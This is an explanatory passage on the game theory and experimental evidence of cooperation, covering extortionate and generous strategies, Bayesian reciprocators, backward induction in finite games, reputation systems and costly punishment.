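*The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) concludes that extortion can't be the final outcome of evolution but can help cooperation get started. In a population of constant defectors, an extortioner does no worse than anyone else, so extortioners can spread by chance. Cooperating with extortioners yields a higher payoff than defecting against them, so cooperators can then spread.

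In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) studied zero-determinant strategies that measure both players' payoffs from the mutual cooperation payoff, R = 3, instead of from P. Unless both players get R, a player with such a *generous* strategy falls short of it by more than her partner does, so, as with tit for tat, she never outscores her partner. Two generous players get 3 each, but a partner who takes advantage of one gets less than 3. In a large population of generous players, he does worse than those around him, although he outscores each of them when they play each other.

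In Stewart and Plotkin's simulations, players copied others who were doing better. Populations of 100 that started with extortionate strategies ended with generous ones. When players could use any strategy that depends only on the previous round, populations spent over a hundred times as long near the most robust generous strategies as expected by chance. Extortion did well only in very small populations, where beating one's partner matters more. Because win stay, lose shift isn't generous, some other strategies can replace it.

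This result depends on the payoffs staying fixed. Stewart and Plotkin later let the payoffs evolve together with the strategies, and *Game theory analysis shows how evolution favors cooperation's collapse* (2014) reports that selfish strategies could then do better.

The evolutionary argument also doesn't help a player already facing an extortioner. Extortioners may be rare because they do badly against each other, but if this one won't change her strategy, her opponent still gets more by accepting 1.91 than by holding out for 3.

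### An agent that infers its partner's motives

The strategies so far follow fixed rules about recent moves. A person would usually ask why the other player had defected, since an accident and an attempt at exploitation call for different responses. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Bayesian Reciprocator, an agent that makes this kind of inference.

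The agent values its own payoff plus w times the other player's payoff, where w is the probability it assigns to the other player valuing payoffs in the same way. The earlier calculation about caring also used a weight w, but here it changes with the evidence. Suppose the agent can give up 1 unit of payoff so that its partner gains 3. It will do so if 3w is greater than 1, so it must be more than one third sure that its partner is a reciprocator too.

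The agent initially assigns a probability of one half to one type and divides the rest among the other types. In the simplest version, the other types are a selfish type that values only its own payoff and an altruistic type that values everyone's payoff equally. After each move, the agent uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities according to how likely each type was to make that move.

Suppose moves go wrong one time in ten and a new partner refuses to give. A selfish partner would refuse 90% of the time, and a reciprocator or an altruist 10% of the time. The probability that the partner is a reciprocator drops from 50% to about 17%, and the agent stops giving. If moves went wrong only one time in a hundred, it would drop to 2%. Now suppose the agent knows the partner well and thinks it 90% likely to be a reciprocator, 9% altruistic and 1% selfish. If moves go wrong one time in ten,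 the same refusal lowers the 90% only to about 83%. The agent attributes the refusal to a mistake and keeps giving, whereas generous tit for tat would forgive a stranger and an old friend at the same rate.

The agent also considers what its partner believes about it. If the agent has just refused to give and its partner then refuses, the partner may be selfish or reciprocating, so the agent treats this refusal as weaker evidence of selfishness than an unprovoked one. Tit for tat can't make that distinction, which is why a single mistake can set off a feud.

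Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the agent in simulated populations where more successful types spread. In one set of simulations, the number of options and their costs and benefits changed with every interaction, so rules such as tit for tat couldn't apply. Reciprocators became the most common type once each pair interacted at least three times. With nine interactions per pair, they outcompeted selfish players as long as fewer than 30% of moves went wrong.

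The other simulations used the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma and included tit for tat, generous tit for tat, win-stay-lose-shift, constant defection and an extortionate strategy. The Bayesian Reciprocator was the most common type in nearly all conditions tested. Cooperation among the fixed rules broke down when more than about 10% of moves went wrong, while the Bayesian Reciprocator still won at two to three times that rate. Constant defectors won when games were very short or mistakes were very frequent.

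These are good results, but the setup made the agent's task easier. Its list of possible types included every type in the population, so it never met a partner it had no description for. The selfish players in the changing games also maximised their payoff in each interaction separately, so they never cooperated for the sake of a later return.

The Bayesian Reciprocator also cooperates for reasons that aren't purely instrumental. Evolution favours it because it earns more, but when choosing a move it values its partner's payoff for its own sake, provided the partner does the same. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues argue that nobody can fake this behaviour without adopting it. But a selfish player who looked ahead, as Ana did with her tomatoes, could behave the same way for as long as she had something to gain, and her moves during that time would give the Reciprocator no reason to doubt her.

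## What happens when the last round is known

A selfish player who cooperates for the sake of later rounds has no reason to cooperate in the last one. If both players know in advance which round will be the last, the same reasoning seems to rule out cooperation from the start.

### Backward induction in ten rounds

Suppose two selfish players know they will play exactly ten rounds for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Nothing they do in round ten can bring a later reward or punishment, so both defect, as they would in a one-shot game. In round nine, each can work out that the other will defect in round ten whatever happens now, so cooperating earns no later return and both defect again. The same argument applies to round eight, and so on back to round one. Each player ends up with 10 points, whereas steady cooperation would have given each 30.

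Game theorists call this reasoning *backward induction*. It depends on the players knowing which round is last, not on the game being short. Grim trigger can sustain cooperation even in a game that lasts ten rounds on average, if another round is always possible.

The argument also assumes that the players know a great deal about each other. To defect in round ten, a player needs only to be rational and selfish. To defect in round nine, she must also know that her partner is rational and selfish, so that she can predict his move in round ten. In round eight, she must also know that he knows this about her. Each earlier round adds another layer of knowledge, so defecting in round one requires nine layers. Theorists usually assume *common knowledge* of rationality, which means that both players are rational, both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

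The number of rounds must be common knowledge too. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that even a very small departure from this assumption makes cooperation possible.

*Evolutionary Exploration* raises a further difficulty, about what a player should conclude if her partner cooperates in round one.

*Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2013) treats cooperation in round one as a critical point, because backward induction implies that a rational player would never cooperate. A player who sees her partner cooperate might put it down to a slip. But she might also infer that he isn't the kind of player backward induction assumes, and then she no longer has grounds to expect him to defect in round two. A selfish partner who foresaw this could cooperate in round one just to make her unsure what he will do next.

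### A small chance of a committed reciprocator

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) models this kind of doubt. One player thinks the other is probably rational and selfish, but that there is a small chance the other can only play tit for tat. A selfish player then has reason to imitate tit for tat until near the end.

A two-round game shows how doubt about a partner's strategy can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose a selfish player thinks her partner plays tit for tat with probability p and otherwise always defects. She will defect in round two in any case, so her two plans are to cooperate first and then defect, or to defect in both rounds.

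| Her plan | Partner plays tit for tat | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate, then defect** | 3 + 5 = 8 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| **Defect twice** | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Cooperating in round one gains her 2 points against tit for tat and loses her 1 point against a constant defector, so she should cooperate if 2p ≥ 1 − p, which means p ≥ 1/3. She needn't care about her partner, since she cooperates in round one so that she can exploit him in round two.

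In a longer game, a smaller p is enough. The possible gain grows with the number of rounds, but the possible loss is still only 1 point. The calculation is simplest if the reciprocator plays grim trigger, as in one of the proofs by Fudenberg and Maskin. Over N rounds, cooperating until the last round earns her 3(N − 1) + 5 against him, while defecting from the start earns her 5 + (N − 1). The difference is 2(N − 1), so she should cooperate if

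p ≥ 1/(2N − 1).

This is 1/3 for two rounds, about 5% for ten and 0.5% for a hundred.

With tit for tat and three or more rounds, she could also defect first, accept one retaliation and then cooperate until the last round. She would score only 1 point less than by cooperating from the start, so she would open with cooperation only if p were at least 1/2. But if a selfish partner also imitates tit for tat, her partner cooperates in round one whichever type he is, and she gains nothing by defecting first.

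### Why the selfish partner imitates

If the selfish partner defects on a cooperator, he gains 2 points but reveals that he isn't committed to tit for tat. Backward induction then applies, and both players defect until the end. If he keeps imitating tit for tat, the other player has reason to keep cooperating. With many rounds left, defecting would lose him far more than the 2 points he gains.

Kreps and colleagues prove that he imitates with certainty as long as enough rounds remain. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, more than 6/p + 2 rounds are enough by their formula. If p is 10%, that is 62 rounds, so in a game of 1,000 rounds he imitates for at least the first 938. They note that their bounds are loose, so he may well continue for longer. There is also a limit on the number of rounds in which anybody defects, and it doesn't depend on the length of the game, so defection takes up a smaller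 share of longer games.

This works even if nobody is fooled. Suppose she knows that her partner is selfish, but he isn't sure that she knows. He still imitates tit for tat in the hope of deceiving her, and she acts as if he had succeeded, because mutual cooperation benefits her too. Kreps and colleagues show that further layers of uncertainty have the same effect. Cooperation until near the end can be rational as long as his selfishness isn't common knowledge.

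The 1982 model explains how cooperation can be rational in a finite game, but only if the players have particular doubts about each other. In a second model, each player thinks there is a small chance that the other prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. Cooperation until the last few rounds is then one equilibrium, but in others it doesn't last. If only one player's preferences are in doubt, both defect throughout. Fudenberg and Maskin show that, in a long enough game, a small chance of a suitably chosen "crazy" type can support almost any outcome that the folk theorem allows. A suspicion that a player might insist on an unequal bargain could therefore sustain that bargain.

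### What good conduct reveals

Until the imitator starts to defect, his partner can't learn from his moves whether he is a sincere reciprocator. If she initially gives a 10% chance that he is sincere, then by Bayes' rule she should still give 10% after a hundred rounds of cooperation.

A partner's cooperation is evidence that he is sincere only in rounds where a selfish player might defect. Suppose half of all selfish partners would defect in a particular round. If he cooperates in that round, the chance that he is sincere rises from 10% to about 18%. By then, the other player may have few rounds left in which to use this information. A long record of cooperation is good evidence that a partner will cooperate while he has plenty to gain from it, but weak evidence about what he will do at the end.

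### How cooperation unravels with experience

Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the 1982 model in the laboratory and found that it predicted behaviour well. Andreoni and Miller's players learned to defect later as they played more games, but players in some other studies learned to defect earlier, as backward induction suggests.

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018) tried to resolve this in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* by reanalysing data from five earlier studies with 340 participants and running a new experiment, in which New York University students played 20 or 30 games, with a new random partner each time. Games lasted four or eight rounds. R was 51 and P was 39 throughout, while T and S were 63 and 22 in the "easy" version and 87 and 5 in the "difficult" one.

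The table uses the same measure of confidence in the partner as the table for Dal Bó and Fréchette's experiment. The last two columns compare cooperation in games 1–15 with cooperation in games 16–30.

| Game | Chance of grim trigger needed | Opening-round cooperation | Final-round cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 rounds, difficult | 100% | 29%, then 20% | 4%, then 3% |
| 4 rounds, easy | 41% | 49%, then 45% | 10%, then 4% |
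| 8 rounds, difficult | 41% | 49%, then 57% | 8%, then 4% |
| 8 rounds, easy | 19% | 80%, then 88% | 9%, then 3% |

Cooperation nearly disappeared in the final round of all four games, but some of the 25 language models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) mostly cooperated even in the final round.

Longer games seem to encourage cooperation mainly by making it more valuable. Many researchers had assumed that people cooperate more in them because they find it hard to reason backwards through many rounds, but the two middle rows count against this. Although one game has twice as many rounds as the other, cooperating in either requires the same confidence in the partner, and opening-round cooperation rates did not differ significantly. Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, asked players to predict their partners'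 moves. They found that the predictions were generally accurate and differed between games of known and unknown length.

Embrey and colleagues explain the conflicting results by separating two kinds of learning. With experience, players settle on *threshold strategies*, in which they cooperate as long as their partner does, but defect from a chosen round onward. In the easy eight-round game, the share of play that fitted such a strategy rose from 57% in the first game to 89% in the last. As players stopped defecting erratically in early rounds, cooperation in the first round rose. But the best reply to a partner who plans to defect in round seven is to defect in round six, so the chosen round also moved earlier. Excluding games in which someone defected immediately, the most common round for cooperation to break down became about one round earlier for every ten games played.

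At that speed, cooperation would outlast any laboratory session, so Embrey and colleagues estimated how each participant learned and simulated many more games. In three of the four versions, cooperation soon fell below 10%. In the easy eight-round version, some cooperation survived in the early rounds even after 1,000 games, but it was still declining. In Nachbar's (1989) evolutionary simulations, reported in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, cooperation also died out eventually but could flourish for long periods first.

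Faster reactions can slow the unravelling, because a player gains less by defecting one move sooner if the partner can respond almost at once. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) let players change their moves at any time during a 60-second game. The median rate of mutual cooperation was about 90% in most versions, even though everybody knew when the game would end. When Friedman and Oprea divided the minute into eight rounds, players cooperated less than half as much.

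### A minority that kept cooperating

Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied play over a longer period than a laboratory session allows by bringing the same people back every weekday for a month. They recruited 113 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 94 completed the experiment. On each of the 20 days, participants played 20 ten-round games with random, anonymous partners, for payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 1.

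Cooperation unravelled for about a week, but from day 7 onwards the round in which somebody first defected no longer changed significantly from one day to the next. The overall rate of cooperation stayed above 84% across the month.

The reason seems to be that 36 of the 94 players never shifted to defecting earlier. In at least 80% of their games from day 7 on, these "resilient cooperators" cooperated for as long as their partners did. The other 58 moved to defecting in round ten, then in round nine, and in some cases in round eight or seven. The resilient cooperators earned significantly less than the others on every day after the first.

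Resilient cooperators gave selfish players a reason to delay defecting. Suppose all other players defect from round one. Against a resilient cooperator, a selfish player gets 52 points by cooperating until the last round and 34 by defecting throughout. Against a defector, the same strategies get her 28 and 30. Waiting therefore gains her 18 points or loses her 2, so it is better on average if at least 10% of players are resilient. The tipping point in Mao and colleagues' simulations was also about 10%, below which cooperation unravelled to round one.

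When 40% of players are resilient cooperators, unravelling stops much sooner. If the other 60% all defect from round seven, a selfish player gets 44 points by defecting in round six but averages 44.8 by waiting until round ten. In the experiment, the selfish majority first defected around round eight on average. Simulated populations with the same share of resilient cooperators remained stable for 4,000 games, although the simulations assumed that these players would never give up their strategy.

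Embrey and colleagues are less optimistic. When they removed the most cooperative participants from their simulations, cooperation unravelled only a little faster. The findings may differ because Mao's game was more favourable to cooperation. By Embrey and colleagues' measure, a player in it needed to be only 11% sure that her partner would cooperate, compared with 19% in their own easiest version. Mao's participants could also have guessed that they were meeting the same people repeatedly, which may have encouraged them to cooperate. Embrey and colleagues accept that cooperation might stabilise in favourable games, so the disagreement is mostly about how favourable a game must be and how many people will keep cooperating at a loss.

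The month-long experiment also shows how hard it is to identify such people early. More than 40% of participants looked like steady cooperators at first, but some began defecting after several days. One wrote of trying to cooperate at first, getting tired of partners cheating in the final rounds, and starting to defect in round ten, then in round nine, then in round eight. Mao and colleagues conclude that they would have substantially overestimated the number of conditional cooperators if they had run only a single session.

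Even the players who lasted the month gave different reasons for cooperating. Some mentioned the other player's welfare, fairness or guilt. Others said that cooperating was in their own interest over such a long experiment, and a few only stated the rule they followed. A new partner could not have punished them for defecting in an earlier game, because partners were anonymous and did not know their record.

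## Reputation and punishment by third parties

If players in Mao and colleagues' experiment had known their partners' records, they might have refused to cooperate with anyone who had defected at the end of an earlier game. Indirect reciprocity, in which third parties repay those who help, depends on this kind of knowledge. In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation*, Nowak (2006) compares direct reciprocity to barter and indirect reciprocity to a money economy in which reputation is the currency.

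### How often others must know the record

Most models of indirect reciprocity use the *donation game*. A donor can give a recipient a benefit, b, at a smaller cost to itself, c. Both then move on to new partners, and each is equally likely to be a donor or a recipient next time. If c = 1 and b = 3, two players who each decide whether to help the other are in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1.

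Suppose everyone in a large population helps unless they know that the recipient is a defector, and let q be the probability that a donor knows the recipient's record. Over one turn in each role, a player who helps gets b − c. A player who never helps pays nothing, but he receives b only from donors who don't know his record, so he averages b(1 − q). Helping therefore pays when b − c > b(1 − q), which simplifies to

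q > c/b.

If receiving help adds 3 to a player's payoff and giving it subtracts 1, helping does better than defecting only when donors know more than a third of the records. If they know half of them, a defector averages 1.5 and a helper gets 2. If they know only a fifth, the defector averages 2.4 and does better than the helper.

For the same payoffs, the grim trigger threshold is also c/b, but it applies to δ instead of q. A reputation among strangers can therefore sustain cooperation in place of repeated meetings with the same partner.

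As with grim trigger, a player also needs some confidence that others follow the rule. If few of them take records into account, she gains little from a good reputation, and she loses 1 point whenever she helps a defector she doesn't recognise. The table shows how common the rule must be for a player to benefit from following it.

| Chance of knowing a record | Defector's average if all others follow the rule | Share of others who must follow it |
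|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.8 | 75% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 50% |
| 75% | 0.75 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.3 | 6% |

Records also take time to build. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, derived the condition from a model in which everyone starts with a good reputation, so a defector can exploit others until they learn of its record. Cooperation is stable only if the average number of rounds also exceeds (bq + c)/(bq − c). With a benefit (b) of 3 and a cost (c) of 1, that is 2 rounds if donors know every record (q = 1), 5 if they know half and 11 if they know 40%.

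### Image scoring and its flaw

Nowak and Sigmund proposed a rule called *image scoring*. Each player starts with a score of zero, gains a point by helping and loses a point by refusing. A player's strategy is the minimum score a recipient needs to get her help.

They simulated a population of 100 players in which helping lowered the helper's payoff by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1. Each player had 2.5 interactions on average, almost never with the same partner twice, and more successful players left more offspring. After 166 generations, every player's strategy was to help anyone with a score of zero or higher.

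Cooperation was less stable when offspring occasionally adopted a random strategy. Among players who discriminate by score, unconditional helpers do equally well, so they can spread by chance. Defectors then exploit them until discriminators take over again, and the cycle repeats.

Group size also mattered, because people in a large group see a smaller share of its interactions. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations with about ten onlookers per interaction, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population over time in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

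Image scoring is flawed because it ignores whom a donor refused. Suppose Ana refuses to help Carl, who has never helped anyone. Her score falls, and Ben, who sees only the score, may later refuse to help her. Ana saved 1 point by refusing Carl but may lose 3. She would do better to help him, but if everyone did that, Carl would have no reason to change. Tit for tat has a similar problem, since a player can gain by not carrying out the punishment it prescribes.

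Mistakes make matters worse. Suppose each player's record shows only her last decision as a donor, all donors know all records, and 1% of attempts to help fail. A donor whose attempt fails gets a bad record. Before her next turn as a donor, she will need help once on average, and whoever refuses her gets a bad record too. Each bad record therefore produces another, on average, before it disappears, and new mistakes keep adding to the total. After about 69 decisions each, only half the players still have good records, and eventually nobody helps. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* cites several theoretical studies finding that image scoring can't keep cooperation stable when such errors occur.

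### The leading eight

To fix this, onlookers have to consider the recipient's reputation as well as the donor's action. In 2004, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for rules that would work. In their model, everyone is either good or bad. A rule for judging donors must cover eight situations, since the donor and recipient may each be good or bad, and the donor may help or refuse. That allows 256 ways of judging, and there are 16 ways of deciding whom to help. Of the 4,096 combinations, eight stood out for keeping cooperation high and resisting invasion by other strategies. Researchers call them the *leading eight*.

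Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules*, describe what the eight rules have in common. Under all of them, anyone who helps a good person is good, including a bad person making amends, and anyone who refuses a good person is bad. A good person who refuses a bad one stays good, so Ana could turn Carl away without harming her reputation. The rules differ only in the reputation they assign to a good person who helps a bad one, a bad person who helps another bad one, and a bad person who refuses another bad one. In each of these three cases, the reputation can be good or bad, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 rules.

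Under any of these rules, a donor who refuses a good person saves 1 point but is bad until her next turn as a donor. On average she will need help once before then, and she will miss out on 3 points when she is refused. Refusing a bad person saves her 1 point without losing her any later help, so she gains by carrying out the punishment. Mistakes also no longer spread. If 1% of attempts to help fail, only about 1% of people are bad at any time, and most of them recover at their next turn. When mistakes are rare and everyone has the same information, cooperation is stable as long as the recipient gains more from help than the donor gives up.

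Murase and Hilbe also examined rules that can change the recipient's reputation, for example by treating the victim of a refusal as good. Some of these rules recover from mistakes faster, but they are stable only when the benefit is larger relative to the cost. Generous tit for tat has much the same trade-off.

It is less clear whether people judge each other this way. According to *Helping in humans and other animals*, early experiments suggested such rules were too complicated for people to use, but more recent ones indicate that people sometimes consider the context of a refusal.

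### When people disagree about who is good

The leading eight also assume that everyone always agrees about who is good. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* compares this to having a central authority that watches everyone and assigns their reputations. In most communities, people form their own opinions from what they happen to see.

In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (2018), Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues simulated populations of 50 in which helping lowered the helper's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 5. Each onlooker had a 90% chance of learning about a decision and misread 5% of those she learned about. Players could follow one of the leading eight, help everyone or help nobody, and they tended to copy others with higher payoffs. The table shows how each rule judges the three disputed cases and how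 common it was in the long run.

| Rule | Good person helps a bad one | Bad person helps a bad one | Bad person refuses a bad one | Long-run share of players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Good | Good | Bad | 30% |
| L2 (consistent standing) | Bad | Good | Bad | 89% |
| L3 (simple standing) | Good | Good | Good | 0.5% |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good | 0.1% |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good | 0.5% |
| L6 (stern judging) | Bad | Bad | Good | 0% |
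| L7 (staying) | Good | Bad | Bad | 24% |
| L8 (judging) | Bad | Bad | Bad | 50% |

The four rules that almost disappeared all count a bad person as good for refusing to help another bad person. Defectors can therefore regain a good reputation by refusing to help each other, and this becomes easier as they become more common. L8 survived, but its followers ended up considering everyone bad and never helped. Only three of the eight rules produced any cooperation. Even when consistent standing, the most successful of them, was common, the average rate of cooperation rarely exceeded 65%.

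A single misreading can set off a chain of disagreements about who is good. Suppose Ben wrongly believes that Carl refused to help a good person. When Carl next needs help, Ben refuses, as the rule requires. Everyone else thinks Carl is good, so those who see Ben refuse now think Ben is bad. Some of them then refuse to help Ben, which looks justified to most onlookers but not to anyone who missed the incident. Hilbe and colleagues found that stern judging, which does very well with public information, ends up assigning reputations at random when information is private.

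Indirect reciprocity requires people to hear about each other's behaviour and to judge it in roughly the same way. Gossip could help if it brings opinions together, but it could also spread mistakes.

### Records that people can discard

An online marketplace can avoid most of these disagreements by publishing one record for each account. But a user with a bad record may be able to open a new account. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001).

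If new accounts are free and newcomers are treated as well as established cooperators, a defector can refuse to help every time and lose nothing, because he can start again under a new name. Others can deter him only by treating newcomers worse. If help gives the recipient 3 points and takes 1 from the helper, they must refuse at least a third of requests from people who have not yet helped anyone, so that the defector's expected loss is at least the 1 point he saves by not helping. Honest newcomers are refused too. Friedman and Resnick showed that while names are free, no arrangement can do much better than treating newcomers worse until they have helped others. They suggested charging an entry fee or giving each person a single identity, possibly a pseudonym, that they cannot replace.

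Resnick and other colleagues later measured how much an established name is worth on eBay. An experienced seller offered matched sets of vintage postcards, some under his established account and some under new ones. Buyers were willing to pay about 8% more for postcards from the established account. In a second comparison, one or two negative reviews did not detectably change what buyers would pay a new seller. Buyers may already have been wary of all newcomers, as Friedman and Resnick's argument suggests.

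A premium of 8% is a modest incentive. A seller who cheats a buyer out of $100 and starts again under a new name gives up about $8 on each later sale of the same size. The loss exceeds the gain only if he expects to make at least 13 such sales before buyers trust him again. A seller who plans to leave the business soon is much like a player near a known last round. His reputation won't deter him from cheating, though refunds and legal action may.

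### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Erez Yoeli and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of publicity on contributions to a real public good. A Californian electricity company was asking residents to join a programme that would curb their air conditioning when demand threatened a blackout. The researchers posted sign-up sheets in shared areas of housing complexes. Residents signed up with their names and unit numbers on some sheets, and on others with only a code that neighbours couldn't recognise. The public sheets roughly tripled participation, an effect more than four times as large as that of a $25 payment.

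This is good evidence that people cooperate more when their neighbours can see them, but it doesn't show that the neighbours treated volunteers any better afterwards. *Helping in humans and other animals* stresses this distinction and says there is little real-world evidence that people reward those with good reputations.

van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016), in *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*, supply some. They worked with a website whose members offer each other services free of charge. They created new profiles that differed only in their history of providing services, then sent requests to members around the world. Members were more likely to grant a request if the profile showed a history of helping others. Unlike the buyers on eBay, who had reason to fear losing their money, these members were giving something away.

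Being watched usually makes less difference than it did in California. The meta-analysis *Does observability affect prosociality?* found that being observed makes people slightly more prosocial on average, though the effect varied a good deal with the circumstances. An earlier meta-analysis of experiments that showed people pictures of watching eyes found no overall effect.

### Paying to punish

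So far, punishment has meant refusing to help. That works poorly in a group project, where a member who stops contributing to punish a free rider also hurts everyone who contributed. Members can instead pay to reduce the free rider's earnings directly, which economists call *costly punishment*.

In an experiment published in 2002, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter had 240 students in Zurich play a public goods game in groups of four. Each player received 20 points a round and chose how many to put into a common project, which paid every member 0.4 points for each point in it. Contributing a point therefore cost a player a net 0.6 points and earned the whole group 1.6. In half of the rounds, players could then see what the others had contributed and spend points to punish them. Each point spent took 3 points from the target.

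Contributions fell over time when punishment was impossible and rose when it was available. About 84% of players punished someone at least once, and most punishment was by above-average contributors against below-average ones.

In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, the players changed groups every round and never met the same person twice. A free rider who keeps all 20 points gains 12 by doing so, and it takes 4 points of punishment to cancel that gain. If he then contributes everything in the next round, each other member of his group gets 8 points. In a fixed group, a player could spend 4 points punishing him and get 8 back, though she would do better still if someone else punished him. In the experiment, any benefit from her punishment went to the members of his next group, which never included her.

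### Who pays to punish?

Punishment thus creates a free-rider problem of its own. *Both Loved and Feared* describes the punisher as bearing the whole burden while the group shares the benefit. A self-interested player would cooperate to avoid punishment but leave the punishing to others, and if everyone did so, the threat would disappear.

Many people leave punishment to others. In the experiments in *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, the most common strategy was never to punish. Of those who followed it, 72% indicated they would have reduced someone's earnings if doing so had been free. Some may also have feared retaliation, or worried that harming another player would make them look bad.

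A punisher can recoup her losses if the target treats her better in future or if onlookers reward her. According to *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, targets seldom treat punishers better in experiments. *How reputation does (and does not) drive people to punish without looking* cites evidence that people do reward punishers in some cases and that punishing can signal trustworthiness. Punishment can also serve as a warning. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* presents a model in which retaliation benefits the retaliator because others can give up some payoff to learn about it and then avoid provoking her.

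If onlookers reward punishers, indirect reciprocity may give a selfish agent reason to punish as well as to cooperate. But onlookers must hear about the punishment and agree that the target deserved it, so punishment is vulnerable to the same disagreements as the leading eight. A person can also earn a reputation for toughness by punishing people who have done nothing wrong.

### Punishment can enforce almost anything

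Another solution is to punish people who fail to punish. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1992 that this can stabilise cooperation even in large groups, if the punishment is severe enough. They also showed that it can stabilise almost any other behaviour, including behaviour that benefits no one.

In a hypothetical group of ten, each member must throw away 2 points a round. If someone refuses, every other member fines her 1 point and loses half a point by doing so. Members also fine anyone who doesn't join in the fining. A member who keeps her 2 points therefore loses 9 in fines, and one who doesn't help to fine her saves half a point but loses at least 8. Each member does best to obey as long as the others do, so nobody has to fine anyone, and all ten lose 2 points a round.

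Similarly, the folk theorem shows that threats can sustain very bad bargains as well as good ones. A group's ability to punish makes its norms more stable, but it does not explain why those norms are cooperative.

Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter found in 2008 that people don't punish only free riders, even when everyone has the same opportunities. They ran a public goods game like Fehr and Gächter's with student groups in 16 cities, except that each group stayed together for ten rounds. In every city, some players punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had, which the researchers called *antisocial punishment*. It was rare in cities such as Boston and Copenhagen, but in Athens and Muscat it was about as severe as the punishment of free riders.

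With punishment available, average contributions ranged from about 18 of the 20 points in Boston to less than 6 in Athens. Antisocial punishment was more severe in societies with a weaker rule of law and weaker norms against things like tax evasion. Some of it was probably revenge, because players who had been punished for contributing little could retaliate against those they suspected of punishing them. Comparisons between 16 student samples can't establish why the cities differed, but they show that the Zurich results don't hold everywhere. Contributing less may be the best way for a self-interested player to avoid punishment in a group that punishes generosity.

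### Do people punish for the group or for themselves?

Players in Fehr and Gächter's experiments paid to punish people they would never meet again. One explanation is that human punishment evolved to uphold group norms, because groups with enough punishers did better than groups without them. If so, punishers should care about whether someone broke a norm, regardless of who the victim was.

Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues (2012), in *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?*, tested this against a more self-interested explanation, in which people punish to get better treatment from partners they want to keep. In their second study, 119 Californian students learned how each of four partners had behaved in two earlier prisoner's dilemmas, one with the student and one with someone else. The student then had 100 points and could split them evenly or pass them all to the partner, which doubled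 them. The partner could return half of the 200 or only 25. If the partner returned only 25, the student could give up 15 points to take 165 from them. The roles were then reversed. A computer program in fact played the partners, so the researchers could control their behaviour.

Students were more willing to trust partners who had cooperated with them before, but how a partner had treated other people made no detectable difference. In the first study, where they knew only about a partner's willingness to cheat other people, they did use that information. They seem to have treated a partner's conduct towards others as a substitute for evidence about how the partner would treat them.

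Students punished 64% of the partners who cheated them, and were no more likely to punish those who had also cheated somebody else. They were much more likely to cooperate afterwards with a cheat they had punished than with one they had not, and cooperated with punished cheats about as often as with partners who had never cheated them in the game. This makes sense if punishment is a demand for better treatment, but is harder to explain if punishing someone and refusing to deal with him are two ways of enforcing the same norm.

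The punishers in that experiment were always victims, but *Looking Under the Hood of Third-Party Punishment Reveals Design for Personal Benefit* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2016) studied bystanders. One player, the "dictator", divided money between himself and a recipient, and a third player could pay to reduce what the dictator kept. In the first study, 55% of the third players were willing to pay if the dictator gave the recipient nothing.

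They also tended to assume that a dictator who was mean to the recipient would be mean to them, and they were usually right. Dictators who gave less to the recipient also placed a lower value on the third player's earnings when they had to choose between those and their own (correlation 0.43).

A second study, with 395 people online, separated the two concerns. Dictators gave each person either 50 cents or 10 cents out of a dollar. Some punishers knew only how the dictator had treated other people, and they spent more on punishment when he had treated the others badly. Another group also knew how he had treated the punishers themselves. In that group, punishers' own treatment clearly affected how much they punished, while the effect of the other person's treatment was about a seventh as large, too small to distinguish from chance. People who had been treated well mostly did not pay to punish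 a dictator for being mean to someone else.

This is fairly strong evidence against the view that people punish norm violations regardless of the victim. Krasnow and colleagues go further and conclude that people ignore how others are treated once they know how they themselves will be treated. With about 100 people in that condition, the study can't rule out a small concern for others. The stakes were also under a dollar, and mild stinginess may provoke less outrage than assault or fraud. Field experiments cited in *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* found that people often punish on behalf of strangers when they don't expect to meet either party again.

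The punishers could not expect to earn anything by punishing, because the games were anonymous and nobody would play again. Krasnow and colleagues argue that the impulse to punish evolved in small communities, where someone who mistreated a neighbour was likely to mistreat you next. If they are right, self-interest explains why the impulse exists, but a person who acts on it may be motivated only by anger.

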